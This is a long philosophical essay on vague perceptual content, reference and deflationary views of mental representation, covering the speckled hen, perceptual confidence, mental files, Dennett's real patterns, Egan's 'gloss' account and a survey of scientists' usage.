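Byrnes put vague impressions between the clear cases of correspondence and the clear cases of no correspondence. But "vague" can mean several things, and an impression can be vague in some of these senses without any doubt about what it is about.

A witness may remember that a car was dark without remembering a particular colour, so the content of her memory is unspecific. A man on his way to work may wonder whether he locked the front door. The thought that he locked it is clear, but he is unsure whether it is true. Someone else may have fond memories of a teacher without realising that half of them come from one woman and half from her successor, so it is unsettled which of the two he is remembering. A woman who hears the doorbell may wonder who is there. She is thinking of exactly one person, but she knows that person only by the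 description "whoever rang the bell".

### Many speckles but no particular number

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle put the standard example of unspecific content to A. J. Ayer. You glance at a hen that has 47 speckles on the side facing you. It looks as if it has a lot of speckles, but it doesn't look as if it has 47. The puzzle is whether your experience leaves the number unspecified, or whether it includes all 47 speckles and you just can't say how many there are.

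Chisholm discussed the speckled hen in 1942. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes, he says the real difficulty is that we are "unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice", not that some features go unnoticed. Fred Dretske later held, similarly, that if you look carefully enough, you see each speckle but aren't aware that there are 47. Michael Tye answered that you see all the speckles without seeing each one, because you can't see a thing you can't attend to.

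Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, argues that Tye and Dretske are each right about some cases, using the example of a flock of 27 geese. From very far away, you see a dark cloud but no geese. A little closer, you see a mass of dots, like the snow on an untuned television. You see all of them but can't keep your eyes on any one, as Tye says. Closer still, you can pick out and follow any goose you like, so Dretske's description fits better, though you still don't see the flock as having 27 members. With only five geese right in front of you, you may simply see that there are five.

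In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton argues that vision often picks up a general property, such as having many speckles, without first picking up anything more specific. Munton rejects the assumption that experience is like a painting. That assumption makes the puzzle seem hard, because nobody can paint many speckles without painting a particular number of them.

### What people see at the edge of vision

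Morrison (2016), in *Perceptual Confidence*, gives a demonstration that fits this. Readers hold the page four inches away, stare at a cross and estimate the number of bars off to the right. Most are confident that there are more than three and fewer than ten. When they stare at a cross nearer the bars, most are confident that there are more than four and fewer than eight. If forced to choose a number, they usually say five or six both times.

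Objects at the edge of vision are especially hard to identify when others surround them, an effect called crowding. In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, Block (2018) quotes participants in a crowding experiment. One said the letters looked like "one big mess". Another knew there were three letters but couldn't identify the middle one. But crowding doesn't always destroy the information. In a 2001 experiment by Laura Parkes and colleagues, people couldn't report the tilt of a single striped patch among others, but they could estimate the average tilt of the group.

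Averages may also explain why people miss things in plain view. In a well-known experiment, viewers count how often players dressed in white pass a basketball, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Nave (2021), in *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*, discusses the proposal that viewers see the background only as a summary of its average brightness, size and motion. The gorilla is about as dark and as large as the players in black, so it hardly changes the summary. People tend to notice changes that alter the averages. Nave thinks that our experience lacks much of the detail of even the objects we attend to. In one experiment, a face slowly changed its expression while people looked straight at it, and 85% didn't notice.

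According to Nave, visual experience gives us a single version of the world with many details missing. We overlook the gaps because a detail appears as soon as we look for it, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever we open the door.

A follower of Dretske can explain some of these results differently. To notice that a face has changed, people have to compare its current expression with its earlier one, and they may have seen both in full without comparing them. The gorilla is better evidence because noticing it requires no comparison, though a viewer might see it briefly and keep no memory of it. The people in the crowding experiment might have experienced every tilt but been able to report only the average. These studies don't settle the dispute because they all rely on reports, which depend both on what people experience and on how much of it they can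 access. Block also warns against assuming that vision is poor away from the centre. Even 50 degrees from the centre, people can distinguish hues as well as they can at the centre if the coloured patches are large enough.

Either way, you are looking at one particular hen, and your impression that it has many speckles is true. Likewise, a map that marks a town of 30,000 with the symbol for 10,000 to 50,000 inhabitants is correct. Unspecific content need not produce borderline cases. "There are between five and ten kittens in the box" is unspecific, but it is always clear whether it is true. By contrast, Nave's example, the claim that there are lots of kittens in a box, is false if there is one and true if there are five, but unclear if there are three or four. "Many speckles" also has unclear cases, but a hen with 47 speckles isn't one of them.

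### A figure in the dusk

Suppose you see a dim upright figure across a field. You think there is a 0.6 probability that it is a person, 0.3 that it is a post and 0.1 that it is something else. You know what people and posts are, and your uncertainty lies in how you divide your confidence among these possibilities.

The figure then stays still for a minute. A post is certain to do that. Let's say a person would do it with probability 0.1, and something else would do it with probability 0.5. Multiplying your original numbers by these gives 0.06 for a person, 0.30 for a post and 0.05 for something else. Dividing each by their sum, 0.41, gives new probabilities of about 0.15 for a person, 0.73 for a post and 0.12 for something else.

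Another observer might see the figure only as "an upright thing about as tall as a person". She can be completely certain of this, and she is right whether it is a person or a post. Her unspecific content doesn't favour one possibility over another, but your spread of probabilities does, and this can affect what you do. Suppose that waving to a person gains you 2 points, and waving at anything else loses you 1 point through embarrassment. With a probability of 0.6 for a person, waving is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. If you had started with 0.3 for a person and 0.6 for a post, waving would be worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, so you would do better not to wave. The other observer's description would be the same in both cases.

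You can also be certain that there is an upright thing while being unsure what it is. Philosophers usually say that your experience presents the upright thing and that your beliefs supply the probabilities about what it is.

### Does experience itself come in degrees of confidence?

Morrison thinks that some of the probabilities belong to the experience. As a man approaches from a distance, he may look like he could be your friend Isaac, then like he probably is. He can still look like he could be Isaac after you learn that Isaac is out of town, so the impression isn't just a belief. Morrison calls this perceptual confidence.

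His main argument concerns what you would believe if you trusted your experience completely, as you might trust a doctor who is 40% confident that your leg is fractured. At some point you would be, say, 55% confident that the man was Isaac. If your experience simply presented him as Isaac, trusting it should make you certain. An experience of "Isaac or Aaron" wouldn't favour either of them. One could object that your experience does present Isaac and you just can't tell, but Morrison sees no reason why you should know your experience less well when it presents a man as far away.

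One could reply that your experience presents only a certain build and walk, and that what you know about Isaac turns this into 55% confidence that the person is Isaac. That reply leaves out the faint feeling of recognising Isaac, which Morrison counts as part of the experience. But that feeling might be an early effect of what you know.

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that confidence is always confidence in an answer to some question. By candlelight you may be very confident that a tablecloth is red rather than blue, but not very confident that it is scarlet rather than crimson, although it looks the same to you throughout. If experience included confidence, it would need a separate level for every question anyone might ask about it, or for a few special ones, and it is unclear what would make those special. Denison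 proposes that experience has a degree of precision, which is how finely it lets you tell things apart. A blurred letter can make you unsure whether it is an E or an F and fairly sure that it has no curves, and both judgments draw on the same impression. People also need extra time to report their confidence after a quick decision about what they saw, which suggests that confidence comes later, though they may need the time only to report it.

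Morrison, in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, replies that most of this disagreement is about terminology. The two substantive questions he finds in it are whether perception automatically sorts things into categories and whether a blurry view of a sharp picture differs in itself from a sharp view of a blurry one.

Block raises a problem from neuroscience. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to vertical bars also respond to bars tilted by as much as 30 degrees. If these weaker responses stood for less likely tilts, and experience included all the likelihoods, a vertical bar should look slightly as if it might be tilted, but it doesn't. Other researchers have looked for probabilities in perception by asking people for several guesses about a single glimpse. Ed Vul and colleagues showed 26 letters for 20 milliseconds each, with gaps of 47 milliseconds, and asked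 which letter was circled. They interpreted the guesses as samples from a range of hypotheses within one perception. Block replies that people in such experiments feel that they are guessing, unlike people looking at a vertical line in good light.

*How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?* (Siegel, 2020) defends a middle position. When a butterfly darts about, you may see it as possibly on several incompatible paths. Siegel accepts that this may be uncertainty within experience, but denies that the experience gives the paths probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.3. She also denies that blur is a kind of doubt, since a blurred red thing can still look plainly red. *Why Perceptual Experiences cannot be Probabilistic* (Colombo and Fresco, 2025) argues that experiences don't meet the formal conditions that define probability. Morrison had allowed that a person's perceptual confidences might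 not add up to 100%, just as beliefs may fall short of the ideal. But if experiences can't meet the conditions at all, he needs another explanation of what the degrees of confidence measure.

Behaviour doesn't settle the matter. In one kind of experiment, people judge which of two cylinders is taller by looking at a screen and feeling the cylinders. When researchers secretly make the two senses conflict, people usually go by the picture if it is clear and by touch if it is full of static. They must be weighing the reliability of each sense, but this could happen before, during or after the conscious experience. Morrison, in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, calls the current evidence of this kind supportive but not decisive. Vindrola and Raleigh (2020), in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, still prefer the usual view, and this seems reasonable as long as that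 view explains the same behaviour.

Different experiences that people call vague may also need different explanations. Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, points out that things seen without glasses seem to have halos around their edges, while a cup at the edge of vision looks red but no particular shade of red. Du thinks unspecific content explains the cup but not the halos.

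### What is in the suitcase?

cubefox asked Byrnes how people manage to think about the contents of a closed suitcase. If it contains a sock, they are thinking about a sock, yet nothing in their model of the contents resembles one. Byrnes answered that they do know a few things about the contents. They know where the contents are, and that they are tangible and smaller than a bulldozer. Nobody knows everything about anything, even an object in full view, and learned models routinely draw conclusions from partial information. This explains how people can reason about the contents, for example by predicting that they will arrive in Rome when the suitcase does. It doesn't explain what makes the thought about this sock, since countless other things are tangible and smaller than a bulldozer.

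On a descriptive account, the thought is about whatever fits a description in the thinker's mind, here "the thing in that suitcase". If the owner had packed an apple instead, the same thought would have been about the apple. So the thought is about something definite, even though the thinker couldn't pick the sock out from a row of others. But the description depends on the suitcase, which she can think about because she sees it. She thinks about the sock indirectly, through the suitcase and her idea of one thing being inside another.

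A purely causal account has more trouble here, because the sock may never have affected her. Another of cubefox's examples, what someone will have for dinner tomorrow, can't have affected anyone yet. The causal account does better with names. Saul Kripke observed that many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it, these people would have a false belief about Gödel, not a true one about Schmidt, because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Gödel. A descriptivist can answer that they are thinking of whoever their use of the name comes from, but few people seem to have such a complicated description in mind.

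Mental-file accounts separate storing information from fixing what it is about. A thinker keeps what she takes to be information about one thing in one file. The file is about the thing she gets the information from, by seeing it or hearing about it, even if much of what she has filed is false. François Recanati holds that people can also open a file in advance, when they expect to come into contact with something. Someone about to unpack the suitcase could open one for its contents.

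### Scott and Yvain

The blogger Scott Alexander used to post under the name Yvain. Suppose Steve has read posts under both names without realising they belong to the same person. He may admire Yvain without admiring Scott, although Yvain can't be in the house without Scott being there too. Ava was in the same position with Hesperus and Phosphorus, her two names for Venus.

On Byrnes's account, Steve's model has a separate part for each name, so the two thoughts can have different effects until someone tells Steve that Scott is Yvain. But as cubefox pointed out, Scott himself isn't part of Steve's model, so we still need to know what connects both parts to Scott. The three accounts explain this connection differently, as the table shows.

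| Account | The sock in the suitcase | Scott and Yvain | A mostly false rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: a thought is about whatever fits its description | The thought is about the sock | One man fits two descriptions | It is about whoever happens to fit it, or nobody |
| Causal: a thought is about what it traces back to | The thought isn't about the sock unless the sock has affected the thinker | Two chains lead back to one man, but this doesn't explain why the thoughts have different effects | It is about the person it started with |
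| Mental-file: a file is about the source of its information | The thinker has only a description until she has some contact with the sock | Steve has two files on one man | It is about the main source of the information |

No single account explains every case, but they can be combined. Descriptions suit the suitcase, causal chains suit names, and files explain why Steve can fail to notice that he is thinking of the same man twice. On any of these accounts, Steve is thinking of a definite person, even though he would answer wrongly if we asked him whether Scott was Yvain.

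cubefox thought that people can make this mistake about outside things but never about their own thoughts. You may not know that your brother is the person who ate your apple, but you always know whether two of your thoughts are the same. That seems too strong. A student who learned the terms "erythrocyte" and "red blood cell" in different lessons might wonder whether she has two concepts or one concept with two names.

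### When it is unsettled which thing is meant

The man with fond memories of his teacher has made the opposite mistake from Steve's, since he has one file on two people. If 95% of its information came from the first woman, the file is about her and contains some errors. If each woman supplied half, there may be no answer to which of them it is about, and somewhere between those proportions the answer becomes unclear. This is a real borderline case, not a counterexample, since learning all the facts about where his memories came from wouldn't settle it.

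Something similar can happen in science. Einstein's theory of relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, but Newton did not. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each. Much of what Newton said is roughly true of both at ordinary speeds, so it would be odd to say he was talking about nothing.

Reference may be unsettled even in ordinary vision. In *Inscrutability and visual objects*, Phillips (2017) argues that no fact decides whether vision represents whole three-dimensional bodies or only the surfaces facing the viewer, and that both answers are equally acceptable. He thinks this holds even if Quine was wrong to say the same about language and thought. As with the frog's food and moving dots, the uncertainty remains even though everyone agrees about what the animal is looking at.

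### Hearsay and half-right ideas

Suppose a rumour goes round that Mrs Hale, a new neighbour, is a retired airline pilot with three dogs. She is new to the street and retired, but she was a flight attendant and has one dog, so two of the four claims are true. By coincidence, Mr Ortiz has also just moved in, and he is a retired airline pilot with three dogs. All four claims are true of him, but the rumour is still about Mrs Hale, because it started with her and people pass it on under her name. We have to know whom the rumour is about before we can say how accurate it is.

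Hearsay can therefore be very vague and still be about a definite person. Kripke noted that someone who can describe Richard Feynman only as some physicist or other can still refer to him by name. But if people mixed up stories about Mrs Hale and Mr Ortiz and dropped both names, the rumour might end up like the memory of the two teachers.

A graded notion of correspondence helps us track how accurate an idea is. When the neighbours learn that Mrs Hale has only one dog, three of their four beliefs about her are true instead of two. The exact score means little, though. If we had counted "has a dog" and "has three dogs" as separate claims, the rumour would have started with three true claims out of five. We can avoid this problem by following Byrnes's advice to spell out which parts match and which don't. The same advice should also help with features of neural networks that match something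 in the world only loosely.

A single score also can't distinguish a wrong idea from an unspecific or uncertain one. Imagine three maps of a district with ten streets, each of which shows eight correctly. The first leaves out the other two streets. The second draws them in the wrong places. The third shows several possible routes for each in dotted lines and marks the most likely one. Only the second map is mistaken about the two streets. A driver should ask the way if she has the first map and try the most likely route if she has the third, but with the second she would have no warning that anything was wrong.

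## Is content a description that scientists add?

Sometimes there is no fact about which of two teachers a man is remembering. One can treat this as a rare gap in an otherwise quite determinate relation or, as several philosophers do, as an extreme case of something general. These philosophers think contents belong to the descriptions people give of minds, and that such a description can be useful, even indispensable, without reporting a special relation between a brain state and a thing. They disagree about what is still real if this view is right.

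### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if you can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this taking the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, you could study the currents in its circuits (the physical stance) or the program it runs (the design stance). It is much quicker to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what a sensible player would do. If you attack its queen, for example, you expect it to protect the queen. You could also say that a lectern wants to be in the middle of the room and believes it is already there, but that wouldn't help you predict anything you didn't already know.

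This can make beliefs sound like only a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares them to centres of gravity, which are points and not pieces of matter. One critic had objected that centres of gravity are, strictly speaking, false simplifications, while Fred Dretske had objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett suggests asking whether they are useful. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity is useful to physicists.

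Dennett then explains what makes a pattern real. His example is a rectangle of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, printed to form five black bars. A printer fault flips some of the dots. Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If few dots are flipped, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. As more dots are flipped, the list grows until it cancels the saving. Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description shorter than the dot-by-dot report, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Calling the whole rectangle "F" doesn't count as a shorter description, because the code has to work for every possible rectangle, and naming them all would take names of 900 bits.

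Similarly, a few beliefs and desires summarise much of what a person does, with exceptions for slips and moods. The pattern is in the behaviour, so Dennett, unlike Fodor, doesn't need a separate structure in the brain for each belief.

### Two descriptions of one row of dots

A noisy pattern can have more than one good description. For example, a code can describe a row of 64 dots by giving the width of the bars, the dot where the first black bar starts, the number of exceptions and the position of each exception. Each number has 64 possible values, so it takes 6 bits.

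Ann and Ben both say that the bars are eight dots wide, but Ann says they start at dot 1 and Ben says they start at dot 2. Their descriptions differ only at dots 1, 9, 17, 25, 33, 41, 49 and 57. Suppose the actual row matches Ann's description at dots 1, 9, 33 and 57 and Ben's at the other four. Each then has four exceptions to list, so each description takes 6 + 6 + 6 + (4 × 6) = 42 bits. Both are shorter than the 64 bits of a dot-by-dot report, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test.

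But if the row continues, Ann expects dot 65 to be black and Ben expects it to be white. That dot will put one of them slightly ahead, but if the row goes on as it began, neither will stay ahead for long.

Now suppose Ann and Ben are watching a neighbour who sometimes takes an umbrella to work. Ann thinks he believes the weather forecast. Ben thinks he ignores it and judges by the sky. When the forecast and the sky disagree, he follows each half the time, so Ann and Ben have the same number of lapses to explain. Dennett would say, as he does of Jones and the schmorses, that there need be no further fact about which belief the neighbour has. Fodor would want to look in the neighbour's brain for a state that depends on the forecast and controls whether he takes the umbrella. That is a sensible check, and it might break the tie. But it only adds data, and the larger set of data may still have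 no single best description.

The example gives little support to the idea that people can describe a mind however they like. Ann and Ben can each choose where the bars start, but if either had described the bars as five dots wide, the list of exceptions would have been far too long.

### What Egan means by a gloss

Frances Egan is more definite than Dennett about what goes on inside the head. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she claims that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

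One of her examples is the account of early vision that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. A mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how the intensity changes across it. Here is a simplified version with six points in a row, whose intensities are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8. For each of the four inner points, the mechanism adds the intensities on either side and subtracts twice the point's own. The results are 0, 6, −6 and 0. The sign flips between the third point and the fourth, which is where the brightness jumps. (Marr's mechanism also smooths the image first, so that it doesn't respond to every speck.)

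Egan thinks a theory of this mechanism should specify the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the neural structures that carry out those steps. It should also include an "ecological component", meaning facts about the animal's normal surroundings. In our surroundings, brightness usually changes sharply where one object ends and another begins, so a creature that computes this function can detect those boundaries. Egan calls all of this the theory proper. The neural structures it describes are vehicles, and they are real causes.

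Egan calls the statement that the flip in sign *represents an edge* a gloss, which is not part of the theory proper. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability the researchers set out to explain, seeing edges. It also lets them call it a mistake when, for example, a sharp shadow causes the flip. But she thinks the function and the facts about the surroundings already explain why the animal usually succeeds and why it fails with shadows.

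A gloss still has to fit the facts. Egan (2020), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, says that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless those states followed the market. When several interpretations fit, the theorist chooses among them according to purpose. If biologists want to explain the frog's place in its pond, they may say that its state represents a fly. If they want to explain how its eyes work, "small dark moving thing" is a better gloss. Millikan and Neander each argue that one particular content is correct for that state, whereas Egan holds that none is correct apart from a purpose.

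### Can scientists find the vehicles without the content?

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists rely on content to work out which parts of a brain's activity are the vehicles. Researchers start with something like the onset of a cue, find activity that correlates with it, and provisionally say that the activity represents the cue. Further work may lead them to revise what they count as the vehicle, for example from the rate of spikes to their timing, or from one cell to a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that if content plays this large a part in identifying the vehicles, Egan can't treat the vehicles as part of the theory and the content as optional. They suspect that her position will collapse either into realism about content or into the view that vehicles also depend on scientists' purposes.

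Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is a thing in the world causally related to the activity, not the content. She includes that causal relation in the theory proper. She agrees that a guess about content can help researchers discover a vehicle, but denies that this makes content part of the finished theory.

This seems right about content, but vehicles remain a problem. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace (2025) points out that realists about vehicles rely on finding the same pattern of activity in different systems, and argues that it is unclear which measure should decide whether two patterns are the same. If scientists choose the measure to suit their purposes, Ann and Ben's situation can also arise for vehicles.

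The mathematical function a system computes may be no more fixed than the vehicle. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir uses an electrical gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high if at least one input is high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If a low voltage stands for "true", the output is "true" only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND. Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the gate to sensors and a robot arm. OR explains how the arm moves in one, and AND explains it in the other. He thinks the natural explanation of the difference is what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side of the arm's grip. If so, the content determines which function the system computes.

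Others explain the difference by what the gate is connected to. High voltage means pressure in one arrangement and no pressure in the other, which is a causal fact about the sensors. Egan could include such facts in her ecological component. She would then have to give up the idea that the function is independent of the surroundings, but she could keep her view of content.

### Does it follow that content isn't real?

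In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta accepts much of Egan's account of science but objects to what Egan infers from it. Wilfrid Sellars distinguished the space of causes, where we explain events, from the space of reasons, where we justify and criticise beliefs. Chirimuuta argues that if scientists admit only causes into their explanations from the start, the absence of content from those explanations doesn't show that content is less real than causes. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan replies that we don't have to choose between causes and reasons. She says that when we describe what someone believes, we both look for the cause of their actions and judge whether those actions are reasonable, and she doubts that we can always separate the two cleanly.

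Orlandi (2026) objects more directly in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. Even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent when it sees prey, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. How the toad works and where it lives make some contents better than others. This objection still holds if the same kind of state might mean something else in another animal. The same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but in a particular aeroplane it measures altitude.

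Orlandi also questions Egan's comparison with measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical state without supposing that the room contains a number. Egan thinks that we use the sentence "It is raining" in the same way to pick out a state of someone's brain. Orlandi asks why that sentence picks out the state that makes people fetch umbrellas and not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist can answer that the state represents rain, while Egan can answer that rain normally causes the state, which in turn causes people to fetch umbrellas. These answers overlap, since most realists also appeal to causes and effects. The substantive disagreement is over whether a state's causes, effects and history single out one content, which nobody has shown for the toad.

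*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* criticizes the same comparison using Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Egan says that "water" and "twin water" can pick out one state that you share with your counterpart there, as 212°F and 100°C pick out one temperature. The review replies that the two numbers name the same property, whereas the two words name different liquids. That is true, but Egan is comparing the numbers with labels for a brain state, not with names for liquids. Still, many people think you and your counterpart are in different mental states, and her comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

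### "London" refers to London

Other deflationists start with words. A causal theorist explains how "London" refers to London by describing a chain of speakers that goes back to the city. Hartry Field and Paul Horwich think that reference doesn't need a theory of this kind. On their view, to understand the word "refers" is, roughly, to accept every instance of this schema:

"*n*" refers to *x* if and only if *x* is *n*

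"London" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is London. "Vulcan" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Vulcan, and since nothing is Vulcan, the name refers to nothing. The word "refers" is still useful because it lets us generalise. We can say that half the names on a guest list don't refer to anyone, without reading out the list.

Field first defended a different view. Egan quotes him writing in 1975 that there are no semantic facts over and above those of physics, biology and similar sciences. At the time, he took this to mean that philosophers had to find a physical relation that reference consists in. He later decided that they didn't need one.

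The schema works only for words we already understand, so it can't explain why the sound "London" has anything to do with the city. Horwich answers that a word's meaning consists in how people use it, and that these facts about use need not take the form of a relation between the word and a thing. Most of the explanation then has to come from a theory of use. The schema is also hard to apply to brains, because a rat's hippocampus contains no words of ours to put into it.

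Huw Price thinks we can explain every part of language by asking what people do with words, without finding things for the words to represent. For example, someone who says "It will probably rain" shows that she is ready to take an umbrella, and invites others to agree or to ask for her reasons. We can explain this without finding a thing called probability for the word to represent. Philosophers who look for such a thing often find nothing suitable in the physical world and conclude that probabilities are either mysterious or unreal.

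Price doesn't deny that some states vary with the world, as a fuel gauge's reading varies with the level in the tank. He thinks philosophers confuse this with a statement's role in reasoning because they call both "representation". His approach is attractive for "probably" but less so for "The tank is half full", because people would stop using that sentence as they do if their saying it did not depend on the level in the tank. He can allow for this by mentioning the tank in his explanation of the sentence, but that explanation then looks a good deal like a causal theorist's.

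### Neither fiction nor denial

The table separates these views, which people sometimes group together as the claim that representations don't exist, from two views that are closer to that claim.

| View | Are there inner vehicles? | What is the status of statements about content? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's mild realism | Perhaps, but beliefs don't require one each | True when they capture a real pattern in behaviour |
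| Egan's deflationary account | Yes, and they are real causes | Justified for a purpose, and correct or incorrect only relative to it |
| Deflationism about reference | The view leaves this open | Often true, but they report no substantial relation |
| Price's view | The view leaves this open | Often true, but they don't explain how language works |
| Fictionalism | No, though it helps to pretend that there are | False, but useful |
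| Eliminativism | No | False, and science should drop them |

Orlandi compares fictionalism to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets, a picture physicists can find helpful while knowing it is false. The philosopher Paul Churchland is an eliminativist about beliefs. He expects neuroscientists to abandon the concept of belief, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release.

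Egan is closer to eliminativism than the table suggests. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes, she writes that the eliminativists are right in a sense, because representation and content must eventually drop out of a scientific explanation of our abilities. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that such a view removes the main reason for positing mental representations. If content explains nothing, it is unclear why the vehicles should still be called representations. Egan can answer that, without the gloss, nobody could see how a piece of mathematics explains vision. This is a good reason to keep the word "representation" in lectures and textbooks, but a weaker reason to think that it picks out a kind of thing in the brain.

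### Who takes the stance?

Explaining content in terms of stances, purposes and useful descriptions seems to assume what it should explain, because a description is already about something and only someone who already has thoughts can have a purpose. If a frog's state is about flies because a biologist finds it helpful to say so, the biologist's own thought needs content too. If a second observer supplies that content, the second observer needs a third, and this is the same regress of readers that arises when a little person in the head is supposed to interpret the brain's representations.

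Dennett's answer, which is fairly good, is that the pattern is there whether or not anybody takes the stance. 42 bits is less than 64 as a matter of arithmetic. On his view, the biologist and the chess computer both have beliefs because there is a pattern in what they do, and the biologist's pattern would be there even if she were the last person alive. Dennett does keep what he calls a "loose but unbreakable link" between patterns and observers, because a pattern is something an observer could recognise. But the observer could be a simple machine that sorts dots into bars, and we can describe how such a machine works without saying that it has beliefs.

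The charge is harder for Egan to answer because she relies on purposes. In the comments on her summary, a reader, Wolfgang, argued that researchers begin with an ability, such as catching prey, that they already describe in terms of content, and that this affects which correlations they look for. Egan agreed that they begin this way but denied that the explanation must use the same terms. That seems right, since people began by asking why the sun rises and the explanation was that the earth turns.

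Her reply doesn't yet account for the purposes themselves. Mace and Roskies wonder whether scientists should also study the practice of adding a gloss, and whether Egan could then fully explain that practice in practical terms. She might say that a scientist's brain is one more mechanism. A causal theory could explain why the scientist writes "edge", and the statement that the scientist *means* edges would be a further gloss. Every gloss can have a gloss of its own, but this regress isn't vicious, because no gloss gives a state anything it lacked and so none has to come first.

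But a scientist's purpose was supposed to settle whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". It can't do that conclusively if it has content only relative to a further purpose. Egan could accept this and say that scientists only ever needed an answer good enough for their work. Or she could say that scientists' purposes get their content from what the scientists have learned and what their brain states are for. She would then have to explain why the frog's state can't get its content in the same way, and defenders of teleosemantics have argued for decades that it can.

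A weaker objection is that if content is only a gloss, the sentence "Content is only a gloss" means nothing. But Egan doesn't deny that sentences have meaning, and a follower of Field can say that the sentence is true if and only if content is only a gloss. Field and Horwich largely avoid the circularity charge, because they don't explain reference in terms of anyone's purposes. On their view, "London" would refer to London even if nobody found it useful to say so.

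### What scientists say when asked

Egan holds that an account of content should fit the way scientists actually attribute it. The survey by Favela and Machery provides some evidence about this practice. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. After excluding some respondents, they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

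On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain's response to a picture represented what the person saw. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. It made very little difference whether the recording came from one neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when an area responded only to faces and not also to houses, but the effect on neuroscientists was too small to be significant. Learning that the area was part of a wider network had no detectable effect on their answers. Both groups tended not to call it an error when a face area responded once to a house. Yet a very large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations.

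The preference for causal words such as "responding" fits Egan's view of the theory proper. The answers about error fit less well, since she thinks that people attribute content partly to call some responses mistakes. They fit teleosemantics no better. Favela and Machery suggest that respondents may not be distinguishing representations from natural signs, such as smoke. But a single odd response in a short description gives a scientist little reason to call anything a mistake, so the answers about error are weak evidence against either view.

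Richmond thinks the concept of representation may be useful even if it doesn't sort brain activity, and compares it with the concept of a fluid. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and if we asked them whether traffic *is* a fluid, we would learn little from their answers about how well the models work. But if "representation" works like "fluid" here, that would support fictionalism more than Egan's view, because traffic isn't a fluid.

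### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Some of the hesitation in the survey may come from the several meanings of "represents". Baker and colleagues sort researchers' uses of the word into three levels. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. This usage is common in machine learning, where people call the activity in any layer of a network a representation of the input.

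At the second level, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. The cells of the retina carry information about which object you are looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Later visual areas carry it in a form that a simple decoder can extract. Researchers often test for this with a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the cells' activities. A state may pass the test even if nothing in the brain uses the information.

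The third level requires that the system really uses the state. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge which way most of them are going. Many parts of its brain carry information about the motion. When researchers intervene in one of them, an area called MT, the monkey's judgments change, so MT represents motion in this stronger sense. (Researchers can run similar causal tests on artificial networks, and much more precisely.)

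The levels also differ in what counts as an error. If you put on prism glasses that shift everything to one side, you will at first reach for a cup and miss. Your visual system still carries as much information about where the cup is, so at the first level nothing has gone wrong. At the third level, we can say that your brain uses the information in a way that no longer suits what your eyes receive. Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't regard the later ones as more correct.

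Researchers seem to choose a notion of representation to suit their purposes, but a question about representation can still have a definite answer under each notion. "Jade" names two different minerals, and geologists can still find out which one a bracelet is made of. Likewise, researchers choose whether to ask if MT carries information about motion or if the monkey uses that information, but they don't choose the answers. So the variety of meanings doesn't by itself support Egan's view. It shows only that people should say which meaning they have in mind, much as Byrnes advised.

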